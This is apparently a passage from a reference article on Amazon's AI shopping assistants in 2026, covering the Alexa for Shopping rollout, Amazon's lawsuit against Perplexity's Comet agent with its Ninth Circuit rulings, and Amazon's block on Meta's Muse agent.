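Amazon replaced Rufus in several other countries in November 2026, including Canada, Japan and India. It had already introduced Alexa+ in Canada and Japan. Alexa+ had opened to all Canadians in June, but early access in Japan had begun only on 29 October, two weeks before the change, so few customers there can have had many conversations for the store to draw on.

Features still varied by country under the new name. Canadians could see a full year of price history from the start, a week before Amazon's Black Friday sale began there. Customers in Japan could see only 30 or 90 days, as Americans could in 2025. The Canadian version also arrived without price alerts, which Amazon promised to add later. Blake noted that Canadians typically used outside services such as CamelCamelCamel to track prices on Amazon.

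Customers in Canada also had other AI shopping tools. Google had let Canadians buy products directly in its Gemini assistant since 4 November, about a week before Alexa for Shopping arrived.

### The dispute with Perplexity

While Amazon connected its own assistants, it tried to keep some competitors' assistants out of its store. Its longest dispute was with Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent. Customers can ask the agent to shop on Amazon through their accounts. The agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back its next instructions.

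Before Comet came out in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Amazon (2025) repeated its objections in a letter on 31 October, accusing Perplexity of hiding what Comet's agent was doing. Amazon sued a few days later. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Amazon's complaint compared Comet to a trespasser who used code instead of a lockpick.

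Amazon wanted outside agents to identify themselves and to stay out of stores that had not agreed to admit them. It argued that food delivery apps work this way with restaurants, and travel agencies with airlines. It also said disclosure would help it protect customers' data and talk to an agent's developer about problems.

Much of the argument was about the user-agent string, the text a browser sends to a website to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to use one that would show when its agent was active. This made it harder for Amazon to tell the agent from a person, which was a reasonable complaint for a store. But if Perplexity had identified the agent as Amazon demanded, it could have done little to stop Amazon from blocking the agent, which Amazon had already said it wanted to do.

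Perplexity called the legal threat bullying and argued that customers had a right to choose their own assistant. It also accused Amazon of wanting to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon does have a lot of advertising revenue to protect, and an agent that goes straight to one product gives sellers less reason to pay for a place in the search results. Perplexity also had an interest in the outcome, since it had spent large sums on Comet.

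The courts went back and forth in 2026:

- 9 March: a district judge in California temporarily barred Comet's agent from shopping on Amazon, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).
- 17 March: Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had put the ban on hold.
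- 4 August: three Ninth Circuit judges canceled the ban.
- 10 September: the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).
- 21 September: Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lawsuit, which had gone back to the district court.

The August opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), depended on the meaning of "accesses" in the main federal law against hacking, which applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization. Amazon argued that Perplexity did this because Perplexity's servers directed the agent. Perplexity replied that none of its computers ever connected to Amazon's. It said the agent was more like Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without Apple accessing the store's computers.

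Earlier cases did not settle the question. Amazon relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept generating messages on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, but the court in that case had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers. Perplexity relied on a case about a browser extension that passively recorded what users saw, but Comet's agent does more than that.

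Judge Milan Smith and his colleagues concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, using the agent as a tool. They also worried that if Amazon was right, customers who used Comet might be guilty of helping Perplexity break a law that is mainly criminal.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the agent might not choose the best price or delivery option. The judges considered this harm rather abstract, and thought it unclear how far customers who had chosen to use the agent would blame it for a worse shopping experience. Amazon's security expert had described several risks, but only one involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

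The narrow ruling did not give outside agents a right to shop in any store. The judges left open whether other facts or kinds of claim would lead to a different result, and they noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon's amended complaint relied on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit, saying that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something it had told the court. This could matter a good deal if Amazon can prove it, because the ruling depended on the judges' understanding of how the agent worked.

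### The block on Meta's Muse

Amazon could block any agent it detected without a court's permission. On 20 September 2026, it began blocking Meta's new AI agent, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the stores where Muse could shop. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) described the block as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship when AI agents do the buying.

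*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amazon's objections to Muse, some of which the company had also raised against Comet. Amazon said that Meta had not told it Muse would visit the store, and that Muse did not identify itself there. It also said that Muse copied account data, appeared to capture and store customers' login details, and showed people products without regard to their shopping history.

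When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent had "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". It said anything a customer shared went into secure storage, where Muse could use it without seeing it. This answers only part of Amazon's objection, since Meta would still be storing the login details. The complaint about shopping history is weaker. A customer who sends Muse to Amazon has chosen Muse's recommendations over Amazon's, and may prefer them for that reason.

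Jassy told analysts in October that he expected Amazon to work with other companies' agents, but that Alexa for Shopping would be the main agent people used in Amazon's store. Working with the largest competitors' agents may have been some way off, because according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

Jassy also said that few customers were shopping through outside agents, because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient" than going to a retailer directly. But Meta said shopping was already the most common use of Muse. Both could be right, since Muse was only weeks old and its most common use could still be tiny by Amazon's standards. Amazon was partly responsible for the inconvenience, though, because it was blocking Muse.

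Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter of 2026, half the first-quarter rate and less than analysts had forecast. Jassy said outside agents were not the cause, consistent with his view that few customers were using them. He expected growth to return to the high teens over the holidays.
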